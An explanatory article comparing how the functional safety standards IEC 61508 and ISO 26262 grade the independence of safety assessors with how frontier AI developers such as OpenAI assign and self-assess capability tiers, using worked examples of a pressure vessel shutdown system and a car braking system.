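# Independence of safety assessment: integrity levels in functional safety and self-assessed capability tiers in frontier AI

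## Integrity levels, capability tiers and independent assessment

Independence of safety assessment is the degree of separation between the people who judge whether a system is safe enough and the people who built it. In several branches of engineering, written standards require more separation as the danger increases. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262, its counterpart for cars, another person on the same project may be independent enough at a low grade of risk. At the highest grades, the assessor has to come from another department or organization. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier developers, also grade their systems by danger, but they use similar words for rather different things. They define the grades themselves, run most of the tests and decide which grade a model has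 reached.

### A safety function and its grade

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly when needed. A concrete wall between a tank and a control room makes a site safer, but it falls outside functional safety because it is passive. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, limits the term to active systems that use electrical, electronic or programmable technology to respond to a hazardous situation. Before the 1980s, such systems ran on simple relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety work, because a software fault can stay hidden until a particular operating condition triggers it. The International Electrotechnical Commission first published IEC 61508 in 1998, after years of work on how to use the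 new technology safely. Other committees have since derived standards from it for single industries, including IEC 61511 for process plants and ISO 26262 for road vehicles.

Lundteigen's example is a pressure vessel that separates gas from liquid, with a valve on the outlet that regulates the pressure. Suppose that valve closes by mistake about once a year. Pressure builds up, and the vessel may burst and release an explosive mixture unless one of two safeguards works. The first is a shutdown system, in which a pressure sensor sends its reading to a programmable controller that closes the inlet valve. That chain of sensor, logic and valve, which has one job, is a safety function. The second is a mechanical relief valve that opens under pressure and vents the gas to a flare.

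The arithmetic is short. The dangerous situation arises once a year, and the owner tolerates an actual overpressure once in 1,000 years, so the protections together must cut the frequency by a factor of 1,000. Lundteigen assigns a factor of 10 to the relief valve and 100 to the shutdown function:

1 per year × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 per 1,000 years

The multiplication is valid only if no single fault disables both protections. By this calculation, the shutdown function must fail no more than once in every 100 times it is needed.

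A safety integrity level (SIL) is IEC 61508's grade for how reliably a safety function must work, from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. A function needed less than once a year on average is in "low-demand" mode, and the tank is at the edge of this mode. For low-demand functions, the standard ties each level to a range of failure probabilities. The right-hand column of the table gives the reciprocal of the failure probability, which is the factor by which the function cuts the risk.

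| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The shutdown function's figure of 1 in 100 falls on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen chooses the stricter SIL 2. For functions that operate more often or continuously, the standard counts dangerous failures per hour instead of failures per demand. Some industries rule out SIL 4 because they don't believe anyone can build and run a function that reliable, though railway signalling depends on SIL 4 functions.

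According to Lundteigen, levels are needed as well as a failure probability because the probability covers only part of what goes wrong. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks, but they have no comparable way to estimate how often someone writes the wrong specification or leaves a mistake in the program. Against those errors the standard prescribes working methods, and the SIL sets how thorough they must be. For example, documentation of each development step is mandatory at every level, but its expected effectiveness rises from low at SIL 1 and 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. A good part of any SIL claim therefore rests on how people worked, which somebody has to judge because no test bench can measure it.

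Cars have their own grade, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. An analyst rates each hazardous event for severity (how badly it could hurt people), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter) and controllability (whether the driver or others could still avoid the harm). Unintended hard braking on a motorway gets a high grade because people could die, cars spend a lot of time on motorways, and the driver behind has little chance to react. The grade attaches to a safety goal, here that the car must not brake unintentionally, and the requirements that serve the goal inherit the grade. *ISO 26262:2018 Overview for Functional Safety Engineers* (2019), a set of training slides from Omnex, explains that a further mark below A, QM, requires only an ordinary quality management system. ASIL letters don't convert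 neatly into SIL numbers, but both scales grade how much the protection must reduce risk.

### Four checks that people confuse

Once a function has its grade, people check the work in several ways that have similar names. *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a guide from the 61508 Association, a British industry body, lists the standards' definitions of four of these checks side by side. The table applies the four checks to the tank.

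| Check | What it asks | On the tank | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the output of this phase meet the requirements for this phase? | Does the program contain the shutdown pressure from the design document? | Project engineers, as ordinary quality work in every phase |
| Validation | Does the finished, installed system meet the safety specification in every respect? | Does a high-pressure signal really close the inlet valve in the specified time? | The project team, on the complete system |
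| Functional safety audit | Do people follow the planned procedures, and do the procedures work? | When someone altered the shutdown pressure, did the change go through the approval procedure? | An independent examiner, typically within the company's quality system |
| Functional safety assessment | On the evidence, has the project achieved functional safety? | Was that pressure the right one, and did the hazard analysis miss a cause? | Assessors independent of the work, often from an outside company |

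Verification and validation take the specification as given, but an assessor is also supposed to ask whether the requirements themselves are complete and sufficient. Suppose the relief valve is too small for the flow and provides no protection. The shutdown function can still match its specification line by line and pass both checks, while the tank overpressures once in 100 years instead of once in 1,000. The assessor is supposed to catch this. The 61508 Association, citing a paper from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, attributes almost half of past serious incidents to specification errors.

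Audit and assessment cause the most confusion, according to the Association, and both are mandatory. An auditor checks whether people followed the procedures but does not judge whether the system is safe. The assessor makes that judgment, using the audit records among other evidence, and recommends accepting the system, accepting it with qualifications or rejecting it. The assessment has to happen before the hazard exists, which for the tank means before anyone lets the gas in.

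The assessment is smaller than its name suggests. Lundteigen estimates that one or two people need a few days to prepare and another day or two for the visit and interviews. They spot-check the main documents without reading everything, so the result depends heavily on who the assessors are. The Association likewise says that the worst failings tend to lie in areas nobody on the project addressed, and that only an experienced person notices what is missing. Its guide also advises assessors to be less critical and more helpful when a team is defensive. That may well improve cooperation, but it is odd advice for someone whose value lies in being willing to say no, and it shows that formal independence doesn't settle how critical an assessor will be.

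ISO 26262 has a similar set of checks, called confirmation measures. The confirmation review examines a single document or other work product, the functional safety audit examines the process, and the functional safety assessment examines the safety that the item has achieved.

### Capability tiers

A capability tier is a level in a frontier developer's safety framework. A model reaches a tier when it can do specified dangerous things, and the developer must then apply specified safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two tiers, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. High means roughly that the model makes existing routes to severe harm considerably more dangerous, and Critical that it opens a new kind of route. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people,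 or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, equipped with tools, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks with no human involved. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a broad goal.

The current example is OpenAI's model Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out the Critical tier. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that OpenAI was still testing the model and had not yet classified it, but had already paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI designated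 Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The definition of Critical may change, because *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported two weeks before the designation that the company was revising the framework.

A SIL and a capability tier describe different things. SIL 2 is a requirement for a protective function, in this case the shutdown system. Critical is a finding about what a model can do, and it doesn't indicate how good the protections around the model are. A tier is closer to the hazard analysis that comes before the SIL. Engineers leave the safety systems out of that analysis to learn how dangerous the tank is on its own. OpenAI does something similar when it tests a version of the model that almost never refuses a dangerous request.

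The tank's analysis then ends with a numerical target for the shutdown function, a factor of 100, whereas the definitions of High and Critical contain no failure probability. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it chooses how to measure each safeguard and what score is enough for each deployment. An assessor can therefore check whether the shutdown function fails less than once in 100 demands, but has to ask what "sufficiently" means before assessing Astra's safeguards.

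The order also differs. Engineers set the SIL before they design the function, then build to meet it, though the result may fall short. A developer trains a model first, then tests it to find out which tier it belongs in, and the tests can miss abilities the model has. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because outsiders may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

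### Classification, assessment and release

Three separate steps come between first examining a hazard and exposing the public to it. Classification assigns the system its integrity level or the model its tier. Assessment determines whether the measures in place are adequate for that level or tier. Release is the decision to start the plant, sell the car or deploy the model.

For the tank, specialists in design and operation do the classification in workshops, where they estimate frequencies and divide up the risk reduction. Assessors then review the hazard analysis and the choice of SIL, which the 61508 Association describes as the first stage of their work. This lets people outside the workshop question the classification. The assessors then make a recommendation, and the owner, who has the legal duty of care, decides whether to start up.

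ISO 26262 separates the assessor's advice from the decision to sell. The assessor's report recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection of the item's functional safety, and after a rejection the company must correct the fault and repeat the assessment. Release for production is a separate document, signed by someone other than the assessor. According to Omnex, it must contain the name and signature of the person responsible, the versions and configuration released, and the date.

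OpenAI's framework also separates classification, assessment and release, at least on paper. To classify a model, staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report, and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own leaders, determines whether the model has crossed a threshold. To assess the safeguards, the same group reads a Safeguards Report and decides whether they are enough. OpenAI's leadership decides on release and can approve or reject the group's recommendations, under the oversight of a board committee. Outside evaluators, bodies separate from the developer that test a model or review its safety work, may contribute evidence, and OpenAI said in August that it would ask government agencies and independent organizations to test Astra's cyber abilities before deployment. But under the framework, the company itself makes all three decisions. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical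 designation on 1 September, and *Safety overview* (2026) announced its release on 3 September.

The acts need separate names because each can go wrong while the others go right. A workshop that underestimates the hazard may give the tank SIL 1, and an assessor who checks the function only against SIL 1 will pass it in good faith. A careful assessor may reject a system that its owner then starts up anyway. In both fields, the side that pays for the safeguards also sets the level, so it saves money when the level is too low. When the organization that built a system also classifies it or assesses its safety, the result is a self-assessment, and readers need to know which of the acts it covers. For any graded scheme, whether it runs from SIL 1 to SIL 4 or from High to Critical, the question is who may perform each of the three acts and whether that should change as the level rises.

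## How IEC 61508 sets the independence of the assessor

IEC 61508 has a graded rule for only one of those three acts, the assessment. Clause 8 of Part 1 requires a company to use a more independent assessor as the danger rises. Such a rule is an independence ladder, and each step on it, such as another person or another department, is a rung. Classification and release have no ladders, though the assessors also review the choice of SIL. The clause appears in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), the final draft before the first edition of 1998.

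### From appointment to verdict

Clause 8 first requires the appointment of one or more people to judge the functional safety that the system has achieved. The draft doesn't say who appoints them, so in practice the company running the project does. The assessors then need a plan that lists their names, competence and level of independence, the scope of the work, the documents they will start from, the reports they will write, the resources, and any safety bodies involved. Both the assessors and the managers responsible for functional safety must approve this plan before the work begins, so neither side can set the assessors' time alone. Clause 8 has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

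The assessors must have access to everyone involved in any phase of the work, and to all relevant information and equipment, including hardware and software. For the pressure tank, that means the programmer who wrote the shutdown logic, the specialists from the hazard workshop and the controller itself. Assessors only spot-check, so access matters mainly because it lets them choose what to check.

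The draft divides a system's life into 16 phases, from the first concept through hazard analysis, design, installation and operation to decommissioning. For each phase, the assessors examine the work and its outputs and judge how far they meet the standard. They also check whether anyone acted on the recommendations of earlier assessments. They must examine the engineers' tools too, such as compilers and design software, to a depth that depends on each tool's effect on safety, because a faulty compiler can put an error into a correct program.

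Assessors may work after each phase or take several phases together, as long as they complete an assessment before the hazard exists. According to the 61508 Association, operators often plan a single assessment immediately before commissioning because they believe nothing more is required. The Association argues that this saves no effort, since the amount of work is the same at any stage, and that the findings come too late to prevent rework. Lundteigen, describing practice in process plants, treats the two assessments during design as recommended and only the one before start-up as mandatory. The 1997 wording allows both readings, because it requires assessment throughout the lifecycle but lets assessors group phases. If they first examine the tank just before start-up and find that the relief valve is too small, the owner has to replace installed hardware, whereas an earlier assessment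 would have required only a correction to a document.

Under Clause 8 of the draft, the assessors finish by recommending acceptance, acceptance with qualifications or rejection. Unlike ISO 26262, the clause doesn't require the company to repeat the assessment after a rejection, so the effect of a rejection depends on the owner, a contract or a regulator.

The graded requirements for independence apply to assessment. For verification, the routine checking at the end of each phase, the draft leaves the degree of independence to each industry's standards and suggests taking into account the project's size, complexity and novelty. The Association points out that two simpler machinery standards, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, don't explicitly require a functional safety assessment.

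### The three rungs

The rungs are independent person, independent department and independent organization. Part 4 of IEC 61508 defines them. Sammarco and Fries (2003), in *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, took most of their own definitions from that standard and two engineering reference works when they adapted the ladder for American mines:

- An independent person is separate from the activities of the phase under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them.
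- An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for those activities.
- An independent organization, which Sammarco and Fries call a third party, is separate from those responsible in its management and other resources.

IEC 61508 requires separate management only at its third degree of independence, the independent organization, whose assessors must also have a separate budget. An instrument engineer who did no work on the tank's shutdown function counts as an independent person, even if she reports to the same manager as the engineers who built it. The company's central safety department counts as an independent department, even if one director runs both it and the project. Using an independent person probably helps most against people overlooking their own mistakes. It helps less against pressure from a manager who wants the plant running, because a colleague who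 answers to that manager is poorly placed to resist it.

The definitions also tie independence to a specific phase. On that wording, someone who led the hazard analysis can't assess it but might still count as independent when assessing the software. Lundteigen describes a third party more strictly, as a company with no involvement in the design project.

The independence requirements rest on committee opinion rather than a measured effect. The foreword to the 1997 draft describes IEC's technical decisions as an international consensus of opinion, as nearly as the committees can reach one. Clause 8 gives no figures on how many more errors an outside organization finds than a department does.

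### Two tables with one pattern

IEC 61508 sets the required level of independence in two tables. Table 5 covers the design and construction of the electronic safety system, including its software, and sets the level by SIL. Table 4 covers most of the other phases: concept, hazard analysis, SIL allocation and planning before design, and installation, validation, operation, modification and decommissioning afterwards. It sets the level by consequence, meaning the harm that would follow if the safety system failed when needed.

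The draft gives four typical consequence categories, but each project has to define them for itself in line with good practice in its industry. Category A is minor injury, such as a temporary loss of function. Category B is serious permanent injury to one or more people, or one death. Category C is the death of several people, and category D is very many deaths. The two tables have identical entries, so a single grid can show both.

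| Minimum rung | SIL 1 (Table 5) or consequence A (Table 4) | SIL 2 or consequence B | SIL 3 or consequence C | SIL 4 or consequence D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | HR | HR1 | NR | NR |
| Independent department | – | HR2 | HR1 | NR |
| Independent organization | – | – | HR2 | HR |

HR means that a level of independence is "highly recommended" as a minimum, and NR ("not recommended") means that the level is insufficient. A dash means no recommendation for or against. HR1 and HR2 are alternatives, and the choice between them depends on how novel the design is.

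The SIL and the consequence category measure different things, so SIL 3 isn't equivalent to several deaths even though they share a column. The SIL depends on how much risk reduction the function has to provide, which falls when the dangerous situation is rare or when other protections help. The consequence category depends on neither. The tank's shutdown function is only SIL 2, partly because the relief valve provides a factor of 10. If an explosion would kill several people working nearby, the tank is in category C, so the hazard analysis needs assessors from at least another department, while one independent person may be enough for the shutdown program. Because Table 4 doesn't use the SIL, a workshop that sets the SIL too low doesn't also reduce the independence required of the people who check its choice.

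Neither table covers the relief valve's own design, because the valve is purely mechanical and the draft puts such equipment in a separate phase. Assessors consider the design indirectly, when they check whether the hazard analysis was right to credit the valve with a factor of 10.

### Familiar and novel designs

Only one entry in each HR1/HR2 pair applies. If it is HR1, the level of independence marked HR2 is not required. If it is HR2, the level marked HR1 becomes "not recommended". At SIL 2, the minimum is therefore an independent person for a familiar design and an independent department for a novel one. At SIL 3, it is an independent department for a familiar design and an independent organization for a novel one.

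The rule fits in one line. Number the rungs 1 to 3, and let *n* be 1 for a novel design and 0 for a familiar one:

minimum rung = 1 at SIL 1, 1 + *n* at SIL 2, 2 + *n* at SIL 3, 3 at SIL 4

Five factors push a project towards HR2:

- a lack of previous experience with a similar design
- greater complexity
- greater novelty of the design
- greater novelty of the technology
- a lack of standardized design features

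The draft doesn't explain the list, but the reasons can be inferred. When a company has built the same shutdown system many times, earlier projects have exposed the usual mistakes, and a colleague with a good checklist can look for them. A new design has no such history, and people in the same company may share the assumption that turns out to be wrong, so an assessor with experience from elsewhere is more useful.

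The listed factors only "tend to" make HR2 more appropriate, and the draft gives them no weights or threshold, so a company using a standard controller with an unfamiliar sensor could argue for either HR1 or HR2. Where no industry standard determines which applies, the draft calls for the company to record its reasons for choosing. An outside assessment costs money, so companies have a motive to describe their designs as familiar. That motive would matter a good deal for frontier AI models, which are complex and rarely standardized.

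Novelty also does not affect the independence required at SIL 1 or SIL 4. SIL 4 already requires the highest level, and an unprecedented SIL 1 function still needs only one independent person. Table 4 partly compensates for this. A function may be SIL 1 only because the disaster it protects against is rare, and Table 4 then requires assessors with greater independence for the hazard analysis.

An annex to the draft also advises companies to set and check people's competence more rigorously as the consequences and the SIL rise, and it lists the novelty of the design among the factors to consider. An independent organization with no experience of the technology would meet the table's independence requirement but still be a poor choice.

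### The function with the highest SIL

One safety system usually performs many functions, which may have different SILs. The function with the highest SIL determines the level of independence that Table 5 requires for the assessment. If a controller runs ten SIL 1 functions and one SIL 3 function, the assessors must at least come from another department.

The draft gives no reason for this rule, but a good one is that the functions share equipment. All eleven depend on the same processor and operating software, and often on the same programmers. A mistake in a SIL 1 function can overload the processor or overwrite memory that the SIL 3 function uses. A less independent assessor who judged only the minor functions would therefore be judging equipment on which the critical one depends. Lundteigen gives a similar rule for suppliers: the control system's equipment, development tools and software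 quality assurance must meet the level of the function with the highest SIL.

Designers can avoid the stricter independence requirement by separating the functions. In an extended version of Lundteigen's tank example, the owner adds another electronic function, which opens valves to the flare when the pressure rises. This function needs only SIL 1 and runs on a separate emergency shutdown controller. If nothing more demanding runs there, an independent person is enough to assess that controller, even if the main shutdown system needs a more independent assessor. Separation also makes a single fault less likely to disable both functions.

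### A safety organization inside the company

The independent organization required in the bottom row of the grid does not have to be an outside company. Under a note to clause 8, a company may be able to use its own resources if it has an internal organization skilled in risk assessment and in the application of safety-related systems. That internal organization must be independent of the people responsible for the main development, and separate from them in management and other resources.

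SIL 4 calls for assessors with their own management and resources, but they may have the same employer as the designers, so it requires outsiders only in a limited sense. The note doesn't specify how far up the company the separation must extend, and every division eventually answers to the same board. A safety division with its own budget, whose head reports directly to the chief executive, would have a reasonable case for being independent enough, but a team that the project pays for would not.

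The same note can also have the opposite effect. If everyone at a small company has direct responsibility for the work, the company has to hire an outsider even for the lowest level of independence. Company size therefore affects who does the assessment, even though it is unrelated to danger. A firm of five engineers may need an external assessor at SIL 1, while a large chemical company may not need one at SIL 4.

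*Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, a help page from the automation company Omron, reproduces IEC's answer to the common question of whether the required independence creates a need for third-party certification. According to the answer, which repeats the note, this depends on the company's organization and expertise. Certification is in any case a different service from assessment. In Lundteigen's example, an ABB safety controller has a certificate from the German testing body TÜV SÜD that covers the product's reliability. The owner of the tank still needs an assessment of the sensor, the valve, the shutdown pressure and the hazard analysis, which the certificate doesn't cover.

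Certification companies offer outside assessment for some designs where the table does not require it. Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, offers to act as the independent organization for SIL 3 and above, with "organisational and managerial independence". An independent organization is the minimum for a novel SIL 3 design, but the draft accepts another department for a familiar one. Intertek has an obvious commercial interest in the stricter practice.

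### A SIL 3 shutdown system

Lundteigen gives a second set of figures for an overpressured tank that leads to SIL 3. The pressure exceeds the design limit once in 5 years, and the owner tolerates this once in 10,000 years. The required risk reduction factor is:

(1/5 per year) ÷ (1/10,000 per year) = 2,000

If one shutdown function has to provide all the required risk reduction, it may fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which falls within SIL 3. If an explosion would kill several people, the hazard belongs in category C.

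First, suppose the design is familiar because the company has built a dozen such systems with the same type of pressure sensor, controller and library of tested program blocks. HR1 applies, so the minimum is an independent department. The company can appoint two engineers from its central safety department if that department has no responsibility for the project. An assessor from the designers' own department would not meet the minimum. The two engineers agree a plan with the project's functional safety manager and first visit after the hazard analysis, when they can compare the estimate of one overpressure in 5 years with the plant's records. They return after the detailed design, and again before anyone lets the gas in.

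Now suppose that dirty gas clogs ordinary pressure sensors, so the designers decide to infer the pressure from temperature and flow, using newly written software on a controller the company has never used. All five factors now point towards HR2, and the central safety department goes from sufficient to "not recommended". The company needs an independent organization, which may be an outside firm or a separately managed safety division of its own. The SIL is still 3 and the explosion would kill the same number of people, but the assessor must be more independent because the designers and their colleagues are now more likely to overlook the same mistake.

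Table 4 also contains the switch. Because the vessel and its hazards are familiar, the company could argue that its safety department may still assess the hazard analysis while the outside organization assesses the new design. This seems to fit the wording, but it would split responsibility at an awkward point, since the hazard analysis has to predict how the new measurement can go wrong.

Lundteigen also describes another way to reach the factor of 2,000. The shutdown function could fail up to once in 100 demands, and a second type of safety system up to once in 20:

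1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000

The shutdown function then needs only SIL 2, so for a familiar design Table 5 requires an independent person instead of an independent department. The designers have reduced the required SIL by dividing the risk reduction differently. This is legitimate if the two protections fail independently of each other. That assumption is part of the SIL allocation, which comes under Table 4, and because the consequence is still category C, at least an independent department has to check it.

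### From the 1997 draft to the 2010 edition

In the 1997 wording, the sentence that introduces the tables makes the minimum level of independence mandatory, but the table entries are recommendations. A company that goes below a "highly recommended" level, or uses one marked "not recommended", should give its reasons. So even a single independent person could assess a SIL 4 system if the company justified it in writing. Clause 8 doesn't appoint anyone to rule on the justification, although the assessors must approve the plan that states their level of independence.

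The second edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), replaced the first after a technical revision. It keeps both tables, and their titles still refer to "minimum levels of independence". Table 5, which is graded by SIL, now covers phases 9 and 10 instead of phase 9 alone. The draft had counted the specification of the electronic system's safety requirements as the first step of design and construction. The second edition makes it a separate phase but keeps it under Table 5.

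The 2010 edition is stricter on audits than the draft. Clause 8 of the draft doesn't mention them, but the 2010 edition, as quoted by the 61508 Association, requires assessors to examine the evidence that functional safety audits relevant to their scope have taken place. An assessor who finds no audit records can now object on that ground alone. A company that wants to choose a lower level of independence and justify it in writing should check whether the 2010 clause allows this, because a project claims conformity with a published edition, not a draft. The standard may change further. iTeh Standards' *prEN IEC 61508-2:2025* (2025) lists a new draft of Part 2, which covers the design of the electronic system, though the rules on assessors' independence are in Part 1.

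### The mining version

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body, adapted IEC 61508's levels of assessor independence for American mining. According to Sammarco's *Addressing the Safety of Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, the US Mine Safety and Health Administration reported 11 mining incidents involving programmable electronics from 1995 to 2001, and Australia reported 71. The American regulator had no rules for formally evaluating the functional safety of these systems, so NIOSH wrote recommendations with the regulator and the industry. Sammarco and Fries's report is the part of those recommendations that covers independent assessment, and it has no legal force.

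The mining version has only three SILs, each defined by the injury that a failure may cause. SIL 1 covers an injury that needs non-emergency treatment, SIL 2 a serious injury that needs emergency treatment, and SIL 3 a life-threatening injury. Because the SIL already accounts for the consequence, one table of independence is enough, but an analyst who picks too low a SIL now also lowers the independence required for the whole assessment. The recommendations also extend the grading to what happens after the first assessment.

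| Level | Assessor highly recommended | Assessor not recommended | Yearly follow-up | Follow-up every six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Person | None | No recommendation | No recommendation |
| SIL 2 | Person or department | None | Highly recommended | Recommended |
| SIL 3 | Department or third party | Person | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

Sammarco and Fries drop the paired entries. Where the table names two kinds of assessor, they mark both as highly recommended and give no rule for choosing between them. They list factors that may help, including IEC's five as well as a higher required SIL and a lack of service history. Their definition of a third party includes a division or subsidiary, whereas IEC puts its concession to in-house organizations in a note.

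The depth of the assessment also rises with the SIL. Sammarco and Fries list the attributes that assessors should look for in the safety file, the set of documents that makes the case that the system is safe. Their entries add up to 27 attributes at SIL 1, 40 at SIL 2 and 52 at SIL 3. Unit tests and an independent validator, for example, appear only at SIL 3.

The follow-up schedule is the larger addition. IEC's draft requires companies to assess a system throughout its life, but clause 8 sets no interval and doesn't require more frequent assessments at higher SILs. In the mining version, the first assessor writes the plan for later visits. At each visit, the assessor reviews the changes to the software and the programmable electronics, the reasons for them, the tests that followed, and any known change in how the mine uses the machine. The follow-up assessor should have the same level of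 independence as the first, which prevents a company from hiring a third party for the launch and then giving the later checks to a colleague. For process plants, Lundteigen gives five years as an example of a regular interval between assessments during operation. At that interval, a plant would have one assessment every five years, while a SIL 3 mining machine would have ten.

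## How ISO 26262 grades independence in car development

ISO 26262 grades the independence required for eleven separate checks, including one on the hazard analysis that sets the ASIL, whereas the mining recommendations grade a single assessment in one table. The ISO rules are in *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018), the second edition of the volume on management.

### Four grades, from I0 to I3

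The letter I stands for independence. Omnex gives the definitions:

- I0: the company should carry out the check. If it does, someone other than the author of the work must do it.
- I1: the company must carry out the check, and someone other than the author must do it.
- I2: the checker must come from a different team, so the checker and the author can't report to the same direct superior.
- I3: the checker must come from a different department or organization, independent of the department responsible for the work in management, resources and release authority.

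I0 and I1 require the same kind of person to do the check, but the check is mandatory only at I1. At I2, the assessor and the developers can't share a manager, which IEC 61508 allows at its lowest level of independence. I3 extends the separation to budgets and release authority, the power to approve the work for production. An assessor who has never worked on brakes still doesn't meet I3 if the head of brake development controls her budget or can overrule her department on release.

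The grades are requirements, whereas the entries in IEC's 1997 draft were recommendations. ISO still allows exceptions if a company shows that a requirement doesn't apply to its project, or if it records why not meeting the requirement is acceptable and has that reasoning evaluated under the standard's rules.

### What the three confirmation measures examine

The eleven checks consist of nine confirmation reviews, the functional safety audit and the functional safety assessment.

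The first review checks whether the impact analysis correctly classifies the item (the vehicle system under development) as new, as a modification of an existing item, or as an existing item in a changed environment. This classification can greatly affect the project's cost, because a team that calls its brake controller a small modification can reuse much of the earlier safety work. The second review covers the hazard analysis, including whether the ASILs, QM ratings and safety goals are correct. The other seven cover the safety plan, the functional safety concept, the technical safety concept, the integration and testing strategy, the validation specification, the safety analyses, and the safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the item is free of unreasonable risk.

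The auditor reports on how well the project has implemented the processes that functional safety requires.

The assessor has the widest task. According to Omnex, the assessment covers the documents the safety plan requires, the processes, and whether the safety measures are appropriate and effective. The assessor also considers the results of the reviews and audits and any recommendations from earlier assessments. A weak review can therefore mislead the assessor, who has limited time and will tend to rely on it.

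The safety manager plans the assessment, so the assessor doesn't control that time. The project manager may also be the safety manager. IEC's draft requires the assessors to approve the assessment plan, but Omnex describes no such approval for cars. An assessor can therefore be organizationally independent enough for I3 and still follow a plan that the project manager wrote.

Part 2 has a table that sets the grade for each check at each ASIL. Four of its rows show the main pattern.

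| Check | QM | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the impact analysis | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Review of the hazard analysis | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Functional safety audit | – | – | I0 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety assessment | – | – | I0 | I2 | I3 |

A dash means that the standard neither requires nor recommends the check. For the other seven documents, the standard sets no independence grade at QM, and the grade generally rises with the ASIL. At ASIL D, the reviews of the safety plan, the safety analyses and the safety case need I3.

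The safety goal with the highest ASIL sets the independence required for the item's audit and assessment. A braking system with one ASIL D goal and five ASIL A goals therefore needs an assessor at I3. IEC 61508 has a similar rule.

### Why the hazard analysis needs I3 at every level

The two rows of the table that never change concern the decisions on which all the others depend. How much depends on the ASIL is easiest to see from the way analysts arrive at it. They rate severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3, where a higher number is always worse. The standard then gives the ASIL in a lookup table, which matches a simple sum:

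| Severity + exposure + controllability | Result |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | QM |

If analysts give unintended hard braking on a motorway the worst rating on every scale, the sum is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 and the safety goal gets ASIL D. If they argue that more than nine in ten drivers behind would avoid a collision, controllability drops to 2 and the goal to ASIL C. If they also argue that cars spend less than a tenth of their time with another vehicle close behind at speed, exposure drops to 3 and the goal to ASIL B.

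Engineers could make both arguments in good faith. But together the arguments take the functional safety assessment from compulsory at I3 to advisable. They also relax the requirements on design, software and test methods, and each step down saves the project money.

The hazard-analysis review requires I3 independence whatever the ASIL. If the requirement depended on the ASIL, as it depends on the SIL in the mining recommendations, a rating that was too low would weaken the one check meant to find the error. The fixed level matters most for QM ratings, because if every hazard in an item is rated QM, the company can develop the item under ordinary quality management, with no later audit or assessment under ISO 26262. The same problem arises wherever developers grade their own products, including when AI developers assign capability tiers.

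IEC 61508's consequence table also avoids the problem, but someone on the project still has to estimate the consequence. ISO 26262 needs no estimate, but a reviewer from another department has to look at the hazard analysis of even a trivial item, such as a reading lamp. This is probably bearable because reviewing one analysis takes far less work than assessing a finished system.

The fixed grade has limits, because the project's own analysts still propose the ratings and the reviewer may well rely on the same data about how often drivers meet a given situation. An I3 reviewer may also treat the review as a formality and only confirm that every hazard has a rating, which adds very little. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), a slide deck on the state of the standard by the British engineering company HORIBA MIRA, notes evidence of "tick box" mentalities in the industry and says that people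 use the term ASIL too readily without its context.

As a second safeguard, ISO 26262 requires the project to validate, later in system development, the assumptions behind the ASIL, including those about how drivers respond. If the braking item was rated 2 for controllability on the argument that most drivers behind would cope, the project has to produce evidence that they do. This validation tests the assumptions but adds no independence, because the project team does it itself.

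### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

Meeting ASIL D is expensive, and designers may avoid some of the cost by ASIL decomposition: they split one strict requirement between redundant parts and develop each part to a lower ASIL. The permitted splits follow another simple sum. Count QM as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, and the two parts have to add up to the original:

- ASIL D = C + A
- ASIL D = B + B
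- ASIL D = D + QM

Two parts at ASIL A are not enough to replace one at ASIL D. The replacement parts must also be sufficiently independent of each other, and the company must have evidence of this. Engineers write the original grade in brackets, so ASIL B(D) means a part developed to ASIL B under a safety goal of ASIL D.

Suppose a supplier designs an electronic braking system with an ASIL D safety goal that the car must not brake unintentionally. The main controller calculates the brake pressure and operates the valves. A second controller, with its own sensor and power supply, cuts the current to the valves whenever they apply pressure that neither the driver nor another system has requested. The car brakes by mistake only if both controllers fail. The supplier can develop each controller as B(D), using the methods the standard prescribes for ASIL B.

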